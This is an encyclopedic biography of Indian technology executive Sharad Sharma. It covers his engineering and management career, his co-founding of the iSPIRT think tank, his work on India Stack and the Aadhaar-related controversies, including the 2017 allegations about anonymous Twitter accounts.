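# Sharad Sharma: software executive, iSPIRT co-founder and member of the UN advisory body on AI

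## Engineer, executive and investor, up to 2012

Sharad Sharma is an Indian technology executive and angel investor (someone who puts personal money into very young companies). He ran Yahoo's research and development (R&D) centre in Bangalore, co-founded the think tank iSPIRT in 2013 and sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in 2023–24. He moved from engineering jobs at foreign software companies to a role in India's digital public infrastructure. Much of the usual account of his career comes from his own biographies.

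### Products and services

A software product company writes a program once and sells it to many customers. It spends most of the money before the first sale and almost nothing on each further copy, so a success can earn many times what it cost and a failure can lose everything. A software services firm writes or maintains software to order. Its clients pay as the work proceeds, and it grows mainly by hiring.

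India's software industry grew by selling services. Harish Mehta, a co-founder of NASSCOM, the industry's main trade association, explains why in ISB's *How to be a catalyst for your industry's ecosystem*. Some of the founders had lost a lot of money on products and concluded that India was not ready for them, while the gain from doing foreign clients' work at Indian wages was obvious. The government was little help at first. Mehta says the officials who knew anything about software knew about products and thought of services as low-end work. Fair Observer's *The Story of the Indian IT Industry*, an interview with the entrepreneur Ashank Desai, credits the later growth to common quality standards, offshore development and the spread of telecoms and education.

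There was also a middle way, the Indian R&D centre of a foreign product company, and Sharma spent most of his years as an employee in such centres. Local engineers worked on real products, but the parent company owned those products and usually decided what to build. The question of how much of that decision could move to India comes up at almost every stage of Sharma's career.

### From Delhi to New Jersey

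Sharma graduated from Delhi College of Engineering, according to the biography in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The main source for the degree's subject and date (electrical engineering, 1986) and for Sharma's first jobs is busybee4u (2017), an admiring blog profile that cites no sources. According to the profile, Sharma spent three years at DCM Data Products, an Indian computer maker, working on servers running the Unix operating system, and then directed product development at a firm called Ivy Systems. It also mentions an Apple-backed start-up where Sharma learned that a good product can fail for lack of marketing. There is some support for the DCM job in the oral-history project itihaasa, whose index to an interview with Sharma, *R&D GICs and Innovations from Pune and Bangalore*, lists the company and Unix development.

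Sharma next worked at AT&T and Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996. Sharma "brought AT&T/Lucent R&D to India as an intrapreneur", according to the biography in Entrepreneur India's *Sharad Sharma*; an intrapreneur is an employee who starts a new venture inside an existing company. Sharma made much the same claim in the first person for a 2011 conference, in Sched's *Sharad Sharma*. Another itihaasa interview with Sharma, indexed as *AT&T - an Early R&D Global In-house Center (GIC) in India*, has 1995 among its dates, which would be early for a centre of this kind. The claim is plausible, but all of this is Sharma's own account, and the biographies leave out how large the operation was and who else set it up. The blog's figure of almost eight years at Lucent can only be right if it includes time at AT&T.

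Sharma then co-founded Teltier Technologies, a wireless software company in Clark, New Jersey, and was its chief executive. Zonebourse's investor database entry *Sharad Sharma* dates the founding to February 2001 and names Guda Venkatesh and Alan Quayle as co-founders.

Teltier's software provided what the telephone industry calls presence and availability information, which shows in real time where the people in a user's address book are and whether they can take a call. A mobile operator would run the software and sell services based on it. According to Speech Technology's *Glenayre Selects Teltier for Presence and Availability Platform*, a subscriber could check whether a colleague was free, start a conference call immediately, get a text alert when someone's status changed, and see when an incoming caller would next be available. Glenayre, which supplied messaging systems to mobile operators,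 agreed to build the software into its own range. *Girding the Mobile Workforce* (Carlson, 2003) reports that Glenayre announced the resulting service at an industry congress in Cannes in February 2003. The company planned to have it ready in the second quarter of that year.

A company called dynamicsoft bought Teltier on 10 November 2003, according to Zonebourse. Cisco, the network equipment maker, completed its purchase of dynamicsoft on 12 October 2004 (Cisco, 2004). It paid about $55 million in cash for the whole company, so the price does not show what Teltier sold for eleven months earlier. The UN biography accurately says that Teltier "is now a part of" Cisco, whereas several other biographies say that Cisco acquired it.

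### VERITAS and Symantec

By 2004 or early 2005 Sharma was back in India as general manager for VERITAS, an American maker of storage software with a development centre in Pune. Zonebourse dates the job from March 2004 and lists the employer as Broadcom, a chip maker that much later bought part of Symantec's business. News reports from the time clearly identify his employer as VERITAS and, after its merger with Symantec in July 2005, as Symantec.

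The conference biography describes this job as "a turnaround (of VERITAS India ops)", and later biographies repeat the description, as did siliconindia, a trade magazine for which Sharma wrote a regular column. The figures from the period do not suggest an operation in trouble. In December 2003, before the date given for Sharma's arrival, the Pune centre had 500 engineers, was the second largest in the company and planned to hire 300 more people within a year, according to Computerworld's *Veritas expands R&D in India* (2003). DQ Week's *Veritas Software India to become the largest R&D center for Veritas* reported that at its twelfth anniversary it had over 900 engineers and was on course to overtake the American headquarters. A growing centre can still have dull work or a poor standing with its parent, and Sharma may have meant something like that.

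The reports describe an attempt to change the kind of work done in Pune. In siliconindia's *Veritas India to up work force by 30%* (2005), Sharma said the centre had 1,100 staff, accounted for 30 percent of the company's R&D headcount and produced 35 percent of its patents. It had just gained its own chief technology officer and a discretionary budget for trying out new ideas. Sharma wanted it to move from developing technology to developing products, but product managers, who decide what a product should do and for whom, were so hard to find in India that he expected to bring them in from abroad for a while.

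After the merger, Sharma's role expanded to vice president for product operations as well as general manager for India. Until then, the Pune engineers had been fully responsible for building and maintaining some products, while product management stayed in the United States, close to the customers. Sharma told IT World Canada that Pune would now look for new products itself, and that senior engineers would spend time with the sales side to learn what customers needed. Two ideas were under study: software to keep SAP business systems running, with the Indian services firm Wipro as partner, and a product for recovering data after a disaster. Sharma thought it was too early to say how many products would result. In a profile the next spring, *Inside a Leaders Cabin, called mind* (Revanna, 2006), he saw an opening for new products in the market between the large companies that VERITAS served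 and Symantec's consumers.

Sharma left Symantec in 2006 and worked on buyouts for about a year. He aimed to take mid-sized software product companies private by buying all their publicly traded shares, according to siliconindia's *Sharad Sharma takes over as CEO of Yahoo! India R&D* (2007). The magazine did not name the companies or the backers.

### Yahoo, 2007–2009

Yahoo opened its Bangalore centre in 2003 as its first R&D centre outside the United States and hoped to have 150 engineers there by the end of 2004, according to KDnuggets' *Yahoo sets up India development center* (2003). By April 2007, when the company named Sharma chief executive of Yahoo India R&D, the staff had passed 1,000. That growth took place under his predecessor, Venkat Panchapakesan, who moved to a larger engineering job at the parent company in the United States. Sharma ran engineering, with Jawahar Malhotra as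 chief technology officer, while George Zacharias ran Yahoo's business in India as managing director.

The appointment was part of a global reorganisation. Yahoo had divided its overseas research into Asia, Europe and emerging markets, and gave Bangalore the lead on emerging markets, as afaqs! (2007) reported. Co-founder David Filo flew in to open a five-storey building of 220,000 square feet, one day before Yahoo's rival AOL launched its Indian site. The Indian market was still small. Business Standard's *Yahoo! bullish on India growth* put it at roughly 25 million internet users a month and $60 million a year in online advertising, so Yahoo was betting on future growth.

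Yahoo launched two Indian services that same week, neither of which should be credited to Sharma. Our City gathered news, photographs and users' contributions for 20 cities. CE Infosystems, the outside firm behind MapmyIndia, built India Maps, which covered 170 cities, 4,785 towns and about 220,000 villages.

The products of the next two years are harder to attribute. The clearest case is Glue Pages, which combined text, images and video on one search page for selected topics such as health, travel and finance. Pranesh Anthapur, chief operating officer of Yahoo's Bangalore centre, said in Business Standard's *Yahoo! India launches Glue Pages Beta* that engineers there developed it and that the company released it in India before other markets. The launch was in May 2008. exchange4media's *Yahoo! India launches local information destination* (2008) lists other Indian launches from that period: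 driving directions in February, walking routes in April and a local listings service in June. Yahoo already offered the listings service in the United States and Britain. For India, it added auto-rickshaw fares and entries for milkmen, according to ABC News' *Yahoo Launches Neighborhood Information Service in India*.

Shouvick Mukherjee, Sharma's successor, gave a longer list in an interview with Eluvangal, *China is 10-15 years behind India in service and product industries*. He said that all of Yahoo's image, audio and video search ran from India, and that engineers there had built the cricket site, a film site for emerging markets, products for the HotJobs recruitment service and much of the search advertising system. Some of this began before Sharma, since HotJobs was already on the centre's agenda in 2003. Mukherjee also said that when he arrived, the staff waited each morning for a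 call from the United States to tell them what to do. About a year later the centre started to get its own product managers, and it eventually took part in the company's strategy discussions, though large projects still needed American money. This change happened at least partly in Sharma's time and resembles what Sharma had tried at Pune, but Mukherjee credited nobody by name. The centre continued to grow in importance after Sharma left. Daily FT's *Yahoo! India delivers 30% of global IP*, published during Mukherjee's tenure, put Bangalore's share of the company's intellectual property at close to 30 percent, up from 12 percent a couple of years earlier.

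Sharma's centre, Yahoo India R&D, also tried to attract outside programmers. In 2007, after similar events in Sunnyvale and London, it held an Open Hack Day in Bangalore, where developers built small applications on Yahoo's services. About 350 people took part in another in February 2009. Yahoo was then opening its mail service to outside developers, and Sharma considered this the right way to get Indians to adapt Yahoo's applications to local needs, according to domain-b's *Yahoo! The BOSS is coming* (2009).

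In February 2008 Microsoft made a $44.6 billion takeover bid for the parent company, Yahoo, which resisted it. Yahoo also announced 1,000 job cuts worldwide, about 40 of them in Bangalore. During this period it opened a research laboratory in the city, as Rediff's *Yahoo! launches R&D lab in India* (2008) reported. Sharma publicly welcomed the laboratory, but Rajeev Rastogi, formerly of Bell Labs India, headed it. Rastogi told Jacob (2008), in *Yahoo! launches new lab in Bangalore*, that Yahoo India R&D handled new products and engineering, while the laboratory did long-term research.

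On 27 February 2009 a Yahoo India spokesperson said that Sharma was leaving "to pursue other opportunities" and that Mukherjee would take over, according to Business Standard's *Yahoo! India R&D head quits* (2009). News had just come that the company's chief financial officer was leaving too. Business Standard's *Yahoo! CFO Blake Jorgensen to quit* (2009) noted that Carol Bartz, chief executive since January, was reportedly about to reorganise the whole company. The timing suggests a link with Sharma's exit, but neither report mentioned one.

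### Investor and organiser

Sharma's job at Yahoo was his last at a large company. According to the blog profile, he then became entrepreneur-in-residence at Canaan Partners, a venture capital firm. People in such posts usually develop ideas for a new company with the firm's support. Around 2011, according to the same profile, he co-founded BrandSigma, a New York company that applied statistics to large data sets to help firms manage their brands. Inc42's *10 Years Of iSPIRT* lists him as its chief executive in February 2013. The UN biography does not mention BrandSigma.

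Sharma began investing earlier, after Teltier. In the interview *Can India move from providing "bodies" to building products?* he said that he had not thought investing the best use of his money. He backed companies that were trying to disrupt markets with technology, as Teltier had, and this let him "live my dream through other entrepreneurs". The UN biography puts the number of investments at over two dozen, and the blog mentions a dozen known ones. Neither lists them, so it is impossible to judge how they turned out. One company the sources name is the matchmaking site BharatMatrimony, now Matrimony.com. Zonebourse lists Sharma on the company's board from October 2007 to February 2009, during his years at Yahoo. The blog places the board seat before Yahoo and also treats the company as one of his investments, but a board seat alone does not show that Sharma put in money.

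The account of Sharma's role in the India Innovation Fund also rests on biographies. The UN page credits him with "a crucial role" in the success of the fund, which it calls India's first to focus on intellectual property. Ideaspring Capital, an investment firm he advises, has nearly the same sentence on its page *Sharad Sharma*. Neither page explains his role or gives the fund's size or returns.

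Sharma chaired NASSCOM's Product Forum, the part of the association concerned with product companies, and sat on its Executive Council from 2009 to 2013. He was advocating for products inside a body that services firms had built, and in the interview he called himself "always an outsider to the services sector". He traced the push for products to 2007, when a small group formed around the then-unpopular belief that innovation in IT services was not the only kind worth having. The group had no money. Its members worked on weekends and borrowed their method from open-source software, where volunteers build something that anyone may use. Some of the product advocates later left NASSCOM to launch iSPIRT in February 2013.

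## Founding iSPIRT, 2012–2013

The plan for a separate organisation began with Avinash Raghava, who left NASSCOM in February 2012 after ten years there. He took a job at One97, the company behind the payments brand Paytm, but still wanted to work for India's product companies. His later post on iSPIRT's blog is the fullest first-hand account of the founding.

Raghava first approached Vishnu Dusad, managing director of the banking software company Nucleus Software. Dusad then persuaded Bharat Goenka, co-founder of the business software company Tally Solutions, and Sharma, who chaired NASSCOM's Product Forum at the time. The group would hold a few calls, then get busy and do nothing for weeks until Raghava nudged them again. One97's founder, Vijay Shekhar Sharma, promised to support Raghava whether or not he stayed on the payroll. On 15 August 2012, India's Independence Day, Goenka and Sharad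 Sharma met at Tally's office, and Dusad and Raghava joined by phone from Delhi. Raghava considers that meeting the founding of iSPIRT.

iSPIRT's volunteer handbook (2017) traces the organisation's way of working to three years earlier, on 17 August 2009, when Sharma and three others agreed at his dining table to rely on volunteers. According to iSPIRT's FAQ, a first attempt to unite the volunteer teams in one body, the Laldora Foundation, followed in 2011–12. The accounts are compatible, since Sharma already had a method and a circle of volunteers when Raghava and Dusad pushed for a new organisation.

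### Sharma's part in the design

Sharma came up with the name SPIRT, for Software Product Industry Roundtable. The company registry rejected it twice, so Raghava put an "i" for India in front, and the third application succeeded.

Sharma's more important contribution was the choice of a think tank over a trade body. Outsiders had advised the group to set up another trade association, which would have recruited member companies and spoken for them. Sharma argued for an organisation without members, funded by grants and donations, and Raghava recalls that he had his facts and data ready. iSPIRT's FAQ says that a think tank can take a long view, whereas a trade body tends to turn into a short-term lobby group. The choice made iSPIRT less accountable, because product companies in general lacked the power that an association's members have to press its leaders to change course.

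According to Raghava, Sharma also set out the three lines of work, which he explained in Inc42's *iSPIRT, A Think Tank With A Difference*. The policy work was meant to turn ideas into proposals for the government. Playbooks were practical lessons that experienced founders passed on to newer ones in small closed sessions. Market catalysts were joint programmes for problems that no single company could solve, such as getting foreign buyers to listen.

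To raise money, Raghava and Sharma drew up a list of 30 to 35 founders of product companies. (Raghava dates the list to December 2013, which must be a mistake for 2012.) Sharma led a pitch of 20 to 30 minutes to each founder, in person in Bangalore and by phone elsewhere, on why iSPIRT was needed and how it would differ from a trade body. Most agreed to donate. Pallav Nadhani of the charting software company FusionCharts asked many hard questions, while some early-stage companies paid without asking where the money would go. iSPIRT's *Our Donors* now lists 32 names in the Founder Circle, including Sharma's. The first meeting took place on 4 February 2013 at the Bangalore office of Pramati Technologies, another product company, after the group missed its planned launch on 26 January.

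### The founders' grievance

Product companies were a very small part of the industry that NASSCOM represented. *It's not about services only* (Chandran and Shinde) cites the association's estimate that exports in 2013 were about $1.6 billion for software products and $76 billion for IT services. *iSpirt a think tank* (Das, 2013) gives $1.5 billion and $40 billion for the previous year. Services exports cannot have nearly doubled in a year, so the larger figure probably includes related work such as outsourced business processes. By either estimate, product exports were 2 to 4 percent of the size of services exports.

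Goenka thought this imbalance shaped what NASSCOM asked of the government. He told Chandran and Shinde that product companies had less weight there than services companies. He argued that a small policy change for services would visibly move the economy, while nobody could measure the effect of a change for products, so any intervention would favour services. This argument about incentives would hold even if everyone at NASSCOM wished product companies well. Goenka was milder with Das, saying only that it would be unfair to load NASSCOM with so many frequent demands.

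Not all the founders blamed NASSCOM. Hanuman Tripathi of the banking software company Infrasoft Technologies said that India had needed an outsourcing story twenty years earlier. He doubted that the industry would have reached $100 billion if NASSCOM had focused on products then.

### Three policy papers

Within a month of the launch, iSPIRT had published three policy papers, which Chandran and Shinde summarise. The first dealt with a tax problem arising from India's division of powers, under which the central government could tax manufacturing and services and the states could tax trade in goods. Tax officials classed boxed software on CD as a good and custom programming as a service. Most other software fitted neither description, so a seller could owe both state value-added tax and central service tax. The paper partly blamed the industry for not giving policymakers a clear definition.

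The second paper was about government purchasing. Hareish Gur of Newgen Technologies complained that foreign companies and consultants were using cartels and restrictive practices to keep Indian products out of public tenders. He warned of what had happened in telecoms, where India had bought $24 billion of equipment in the previous year, less than 5 percent of it from Indian companies, while China had used its home market to build an industry. According to Chokkapan, in *NASSCOM offshoot iSpirt chalks out future road map*, Ajay Sharma, another founder, listed "preferential buying mandates" among the policies iSPIRT would pursue. In a later FAQ, iSPIRT favours a level playing field and rejects protectionism, a position that is hard to reconcile with reserving purchases for domestic firms.

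The third paper dealt with company ownership and investment. Once an Indian product began to sell abroad, investors and advisers would tell the founders to move at least the holding company out of India. Nitin Singhal of Fresco Global and Kunal Bajaj, an adviser to iSPIRT, wrote that India had lost dozens of promising start-ups this way in a year. Singhal said setting up a company took up to three months and $1,000 in India, compared with ten minutes and $20 in Britain. Retroactive rule changes also made foreign investors nervous. The people making these complaints had a direct interest in the outcome, but the tax and incorporation problems were specific enough for a government to check and fix.

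### M&A Connect

M&A Connect, the first of the market catalysts to get much attention, aimed to help foreign companies buy Indian start-ups. American acquirers worried about who owned an Indian company's intellectual property and how they would absorb its staff, so they paid less. Many had never heard of the companies. In *iSPIRT*, a teaching case from Stanford's business school, Hasan and Rosenthal (2015) list this problem of discovery as one of three obstacles iSPIRT identified, along with government rules and founders' lack of readiness. The programme was the work of one man, Sanat Rao, who built relationships with the acquisitions departments of companies such as Google, Autodesk and Intel and matched them with start-ups, according to the second part of the case.

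Sharma told Inc42 that he expected at least 40 deals worth under $40 million each within three years, up from a handful in the previous three. Lavakare (2015), in *How iSPIRT is helping Indian software product startups get exposure to international markets*, names five that iSPIRT had helped, including Twitter's purchase of ZipDial and Facebook's of Little Eye Labs. Sharma said that the buyer, the seller or both had publicly credited iSPIRT in each case. This suggests that iSPIRT contributed, but it doesn't show which sales would have happened anyway, and five is far fewer than the 40 Sharma expected. The deals were also in some tension with the mission, because Sharma wanted India to have brands like Sony or Samsung, and most of the deals passed young Indian products to American owners.

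### A split or an addition?

The Times of India broke the story on 3 February 2013, a day before the launch. It reported that about 30 product firms had broken away from NASSCOM in the first revolt since its founding in 1988, according to domain-b's *Software product firms break away from Nasscom to float own body* (2013). NASSCOM called such reports factually incorrect. Its president, Som Mittal, said iSPIRT was a think tank, not a breakaway group, and pointed out that two iSPIRT volunteers, Sharma and Anand Deshpande of Persistent Systems, sat on NASSCOM's Executive Council. Sharma told Chandran (2013), in *Software product firms join hands to form new 'think tank'*, that the new body would complement NASSCOM and that about a dozen founding members belonged to both.

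By March, 17 of the 30 had both affiliations, according to Chandran and Shinde, whose article still called iSPIRT a breakaway association. But Inc42 wrote in 2023 that all 30 founders were NASSCOM members at the time and that iSPIRT was a spin-off from NASSCOM's product conference.

The denials were right about membership, since iSPIRT had no members. But people and energy did move from NASSCOM to iSPIRT. Sharma and Raghava had both been active in NASSCOM's forums, which Raghava writes is why the newspaper story caused them trouble. Two years later Sharma told Lavakare that iSPIRT had "started inside Nasscom" and owed it a debt of gratitude.

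In July 2012, a month before the meeting at Tally's office, NASSCOM asked a committee under N.R. Narayana Murthy, co-founder of the services company Infosys, to review its future. The review began before iSPIRT's launch, so the launch can't have caused it. Knowledge at Wharton wrote that the committee's report called for more attention to products, the internet and the domestic market. On 4 March 2013 NASSCOM announced that products would be one of seven divisions, each with a voice on the Executive Council, according to Forrester's *NASSCOM Restructures Itself For 2020 Vision*. Even so, the committee expected products to bring in only about $10 billion of a hoped-for $300 billion by 2020.

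### Volunteers, donors and councils

iSPIRT's first Governing Council had five members: Goenka, Dusad, Sharma, Jay Pullur of Pramati and Naveen Tewari of the mobile advertising company InMobi. About a year after the launch they published three principles in iSPIRT's *Presenting the iSPIRT Governing Framework*. The organisation would be open about its workings, no individual would be bigger than it, and anyone could use what it made. The council declared itself responsible to the software product industry and not to donors. But all five were founding donors themselves, so the separation depended a good deal on their own restraint.

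In August 2014, 50 more donors joined the original group, under stricter rules. Kirani and Deshpande (2014), in *iSPIRT Welcomes Product Circle Donors*, explained that iSPIRT took no money from venture capital firms, multinationals or services companies, because their interests might conflict with its mission, and that it allowed no donor to dominate. It also refused government money.

Most volunteers work part-time. Those who go full-time usually do so for 18 to 24 months, on a living wage that iSPIRT caps at their previous salary or 3.6 million rupees a year, whichever is lower. By the time of the 2017 handbook, volunteers worked in "rooms", each devoted to one project, and no room reported to a superior. Newcomers went through ten steps, including taking a quiz and attending a general meeting.

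The handbook also describes a seven-member Volunteer Fellows Council that opens and closes rooms, admits volunteers and judges breaches of the organisation's values. Four members represent the main lines of work and serve for a year. A nominations committee draws up a slate for each line, and the people on the slate choose one of themselves. Two other members are founders with no fixed term, one of whom is the ombudsman. Any member can veto a decision, though this rarely happens.

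iSPIRT's code of ethics has four levels, and the level a volunteer signs determines what work they can do. Volunteers who select start-ups for programmes must disclose any interest in them. Those who teach founders may not take shares in return. The top level, for policy work, forbids volunteers to become angel investors in start-ups that might benefit from their advocacy. This rule mattered for an investor like Sharma. It doesn't specify what volunteers should do about shares they already own.

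### Forrester's forecast

A few weeks after the launch, the research firm Forrester predicted that iSPIRT would struggle to make a big impact. In a piece titled *iSPIRT*, Forrester gave four reasons: the government did not recognise it; it had no clear leader and its council members had full-time jobs; it had no business model beyond donations; and a reformed NASSCOM might make it irrelevant. Some founders also had doubts and, according to Raghava, saw it as a one-year experiment.

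The worry about funding proved exaggerated, at least at first, since iSPIRT gained 50 new donors. Volunteers also kept joining. Sharma counted about 56 committed people in the Inc42 interview, and about 100 were active at any time in 2017, according to the handbook. iSPIRT says that it and a partner network chose 50 products from more than 200 to show to technology chiefs of large companies at the InTech50 event in April 2014. iSPIRT had no president, as Forrester said, but Sharma usually spoke for it in public. Forrester's point about part-time commitment proved more accurate than the funding worry, as Inc42 reported in 2023 that keeping volunteers was one of iSPIRT's biggest problems.

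iSPIRT made modest progress on its original aim. According to the 2017 handbook, most Indian product companies still had revenues under $30 million, and the country would need another 10 to 20 years to become a "product nation". Government recognition came sooner, through iSPIRT's work on platforms. By 2015 it had an agreement to help the National Payments Corporation of India design a unified payment system, and its volunteers were giving free advice on the network for a new national sales tax, as Lavakare reports. The platform work had started inside the policy team, but by 2017 it was a separate, fourth line of work, with India Stack as its best-known project.

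## India Stack and the 2017 Aadhaar dispute

India Stack is a set of application programming interfaces (APIs), which are published rules for how one organisation's software can request something from another's. A lender's app can use them to check a customer's identity, fetch her bank records with her consent or send her money. iSPIRT developed the concept and presented it in January 2016 at the launch of Startup India, a government programme. The project made Sharma well known outside the software industry. It also drew iSPIRT into a quarrel over Aadhaar that led several prominent members to leave in 2017.

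### A loan of 500 rupees

iSPIRT explains the purpose of India Stack through "Rajni", a vegetable seller based on a real person whom its members met in rural India in 2014. Rajni borrows from a moneylender each morning to buy stock and repays him in the evening at a very high rate. A bank would charge less, but sending an officer to do the paperwork would cost it about 1,500 rupees, according to ThePrint's *'All about helping Rajni'*. That is three times the 500 rupees she needs, so no reasonable interest rate could make the loan pay. India Stack attacks this fixed cost in four steps:

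1. The lender checks Rajni's identity remotely. UIDAI's system compares what she submits with the personal and biometric data it holds from her Aadhaar enrolment.
2. Rajni agrees electronically to share her financial records. Under DEPA, a go-between called an account aggregator, which needs a licence from India's central bank, passes the records from her bank to the lender. The system keeps a log of each consent for later audit.
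3. She signs the loan agreement with eSign, a legally valid electronic signature tied to Aadhaar. She can keep the papers in DigiLocker, the government's online document store.
4. She receives the money and repays it through UPI.

Sharma told ThePrint that the last step used to involve a debit card and a commission of about 1 percent. On a one-day loan of 500 rupees, the commission would be about 5 rupees, while interest at, say, 24 percent a year would be about a third of a rupee. The card fee would therefore cost the borrower about fifteen times as much as the credit. The card companies offered to halve the commission, but Sharma saw no point in taking money from a moneylender and "giving it to a multinational card company".

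Rajni's loan was still a goal when ThePrint described it. Small businesses that paid the national sales tax could already get short-term loans online, but they had tax records to show a lender. A street seller who deals in cash has much less data for an aggregator to pass on.

iSPIRT has since promoted networks that build on these parts. The Open Credit Enablement Network (OCEN) allows any company that deals with consumers or small firms to offer loans through its own service. There is a similar network for health services, and the Open Network for Digital Commerce lets shoppers search many sellers from one app. Sharma said OCEN "could fail too".

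### Who built it and who runs it

Aadhaar is older than iSPIRT. The government set up UIDAI, which still runs Aadhaar, in 2009 under Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys. The National Payments Corporation, a non-profit owned largely by banks, has run UPI since its launch in 2016. DigiLocker belongs to a division of the electronics ministry. The legal scholar Smriti Parsheera points out in *Stack is the New Black?* that iSPIRT has no legal ownership of any of these products.

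iSPIRT's contribution was the idea of combining the systems, help with designing the interfaces, and a long effort to persuade officials, banks and start-ups to use them. It is easiest to verify for DEPA. NITI Aayog, the government's own think tank, published a discussion paper on DEPA in August 2020 and acknowledged that iSPIRT's team had prepared it. Parsheera treats this as an exception, since official accounts rarely mention iSPIRT. Much of the technical knowledge came from people who had built Aadhaar. Pramod Varma had been UIDAI's chief architect and Sanjay Jain its chief product manager, and both became iSPIRT volunteers. Nilekani became a mentor.

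Sharma's own contribution is harder to establish. In its introduction to an interview with him, the business news site The Morning Context credits him with leading several teams of engineers who laid the foundations for public systems, but it gives no details. Mishra, in *India Stack fights 'tomorrow's battle' for making innovators self-reliant*, calls him one of the project's main proponents. He also sat on a government committee to promote digital payments and a central bank committee on the problems of small firms. None of this shows that he designed a particular interface. He was probably valuable to the project because he organised volunteers and knew whom to call. Kiran Jonnalagadda, the critic who soon afterwards accused him of harassment, wrote in 2017 that Sharma was perhaps the only person whose reach extended from unfunded start-ups to the upper bureaucracy.

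### Sharma's reasons

Cheap credit for people like Rajni was one reason for building the system. Another was fear of "digital colonization", meaning dependence on foreign companies for the platforms on which a country's economy runs. In its annual letter for 2017, iSPIRT (2018) wrote that India had thought carefully about this danger and decided that its core platforms would be public goods. Sharma's slides *India Stack*, on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, define an open network as one without "rogue intermediaries". In a French essay in *Comment les technologies numériques publiques peuvent-elles servir la démocratie ?* ("How can public digital technologies serve democracy?"), Sharma (2023) argues that neither democracy nor prosperity can grow inside foreign private platforms.

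In a 2023 post, iSPIRT declared that the risk of colonization could now safely be considered contained. This claim is only partly convincing. *India Stack* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on financial infrastructure, reports that Google Pay entered in 2017 and came to account for over half of UPI transactions. Indian banks owned the payment system, but an American company handled much of the traffic. This dependence is milder than the one Sharma feared, because customers can change apps and still pay the same people.

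The same chapter deals mainly with the power of the Indian state. It argues that an identity system under state control has strengthened an increasingly autocratic government, and cites pressure on journalists and civil society groups. It concedes that the evidence is too thin to say that such systems always weaken democracy.

By 2025, in Outlook Business' *India Has Missed The Bus to Scale UPI Globally*, Sharma was saying that India had failed to design UPI for use abroad and that it was now too late. Brazil had built its own system, Pix, inspired by UPI, and then taken it to other countries. Sharma contrasted UPI with MOSIP, an open-source identity platform begun in 2018 for any country to use, on whose executive committee he sits. By his count, 26 countries were adopting MOSIP. He wanted India to take DEPA abroad at a much earlier stage.

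Sharma also said in the interview that the core innovation behind India Stack happened outside government, which then spread it to the masses. This description fits the interfaces better than Aadhaar, which a government authority built, though with many recruits from industry. He added that India could not keep relying on volunteers for this kind of early research and needed institutions to do it.

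### Conflicts of interest and public control

The most personal criticism concerns people who moved from UIDAI to iSPIRT. Usha Ramanathan, a legal researcher, told Scroll.in, an Indian news site, that the people who set Aadhaar's framework inside government went on to create private-sector products that exploited its commercial potential. She called this "a clear case of conflict of interest". Nobody disputes that the same people worked in both places, but showing that any of them gained unfairly would require evidence about each person. In October 2017 the Indian Express reported that Aadhaar officials were part of private firms that used Aadhaar services for profit. Parsheera cites that report but says more cautiously that informal collaboration of this kind raises concerns about "potential conflicts of interest".

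A second criticism, which doesn't depend on any volunteer being dishonest, is that private people helped to shape systems that most Indians can hardly avoid, while the public had little say. Aadhaar enrolment began in 2010, but Parliament passed a law to govern it only in 2016. The government classed that law as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block. The National Payments Corporation sets the rules for everyone who uses UPI, yet in 2019 India's Central Information Commission refused to treat it as a public authority under the freedom of information law. Parsheera concludes that bodies like this have powers close to those of a regulator but don't have the duties that go with them.

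Raghunath (2026) is more critical in *Data in India's Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)*. She finds real democratic engagement with the governance of people's data "absent", and argues that letting any developer build on the system has become a substitute for public debate about it. Anyone without technical or legal training has almost no way to take part. The 2025 chapter also finds hardly any direct consultation with Indian society, but attributes this to the habits of a powerful civil service. If that is right, iSPIRT benefited from closed policymaking more than it caused it, and stricter rules for volunteers would not have made policymaking more open.

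Parsheera also objects to DEPA itself. Its designers assume that people gain power by controlling how they share their data, but some might be better off leaving less data behind. A borrower in Rajni's position may have little choice if sharing her records is the only way to get the loan.

iSPIRT answered its critics in a later post by two volunteers, Meghana Reddyreddy and Tanuj Bhojwani. According to them, iSPIRT has no commercial arrangements with government bodies or individual companies and does not even accept travel expenses from the government. It advises officials only on technology standards and related matters, and never recommends a vendor or an applicant for a licence. The central bank alone chose the account aggregators, for example. On top of the ethics code's rules on disclosure and investment, volunteers who leave the policy team for industry must first sit out a "cooling-off"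 period. Sharma gave ThePrint the example of Jain, who stopped lobbying the government on financial inclusion after he became a venture capital investor.

These rules deal fairly well with bribery and favouritism but are weaker on influence. iSPIRT develops each idea with a first group of companies before it opens the work to wider review, so those companies see the standard early and can shape it, even if no money changes hands. Some of iSPIRT's donors are also companies it works with. The volunteers write that iSPIRT and its partners publish drafts and invite comments, as they did with the UPI protocol. That helps people who can read a technical specification, but it doesn't give the public a right to an answer. iSPIRT itself judges whether its volunteers have kept the rules.

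### The anonymous accounts

By May 2017 the argument over Aadhaar had become bitter. Critics warned of leaks and mass surveillance, India had no general privacy law, and the Supreme Court was hearing challenges to the system. Anonymous Twitter accounts had begun to attack the critics. One target was Jonnalagadda, a Bangalore start-up founder and co-founder of the advocacy group Internet Freedom Foundation. According to Scroll.in, some tweets called him a hypocrite, and others alleged that a research organisation critical of Aadhaar had Pakistani funding. The person behind Confident_India, one of the most active accounts, dared opponents to identify them from an Aadhaar number alone.

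On the morning of 17 May, Jonnalagadda suggested on Twitter that Sharma owned the Confident_India account. He had entered Sharma's phone number in Twitter's recovery form for the account, and a screenshot appeared to show that the site accepted it. Other users reported the same result. The technology news site FactorDaily could not reproduce it, because the phone option no longer appeared.

Sharma, who was in the United States, told FactorDaily, "I am NOT operating the @Confident_India Twitter account!" He called the affair "some kind of silly frameup". Global Voices' *Online Trolls Attack Critics of India's Aadhaar State ID System* (2017) later reported that he had accidentally posted a denial from the disputed account.

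Jonnalagadda then published a longer post that named a second account, Indiaforward2, and drew on a leaked iSPIRT presentation. The slides described a group called Sudham, which sorted critics into types and assigned volunteers to answer them. "Archers" would take part in the mainstream debate, and "swordsmen" would confront people whom the slides labelled informed but trolling. Jonnalagadda alleged that this was a plan for organised harassment, using several accounts and coordinated over WhatsApp. iSPIRT admitted discussing a strategy for dealing with critics but said he had misread the slides. It said it had encouraged volunteers to reply from their own accounts and had never recommended anonymous trolling.

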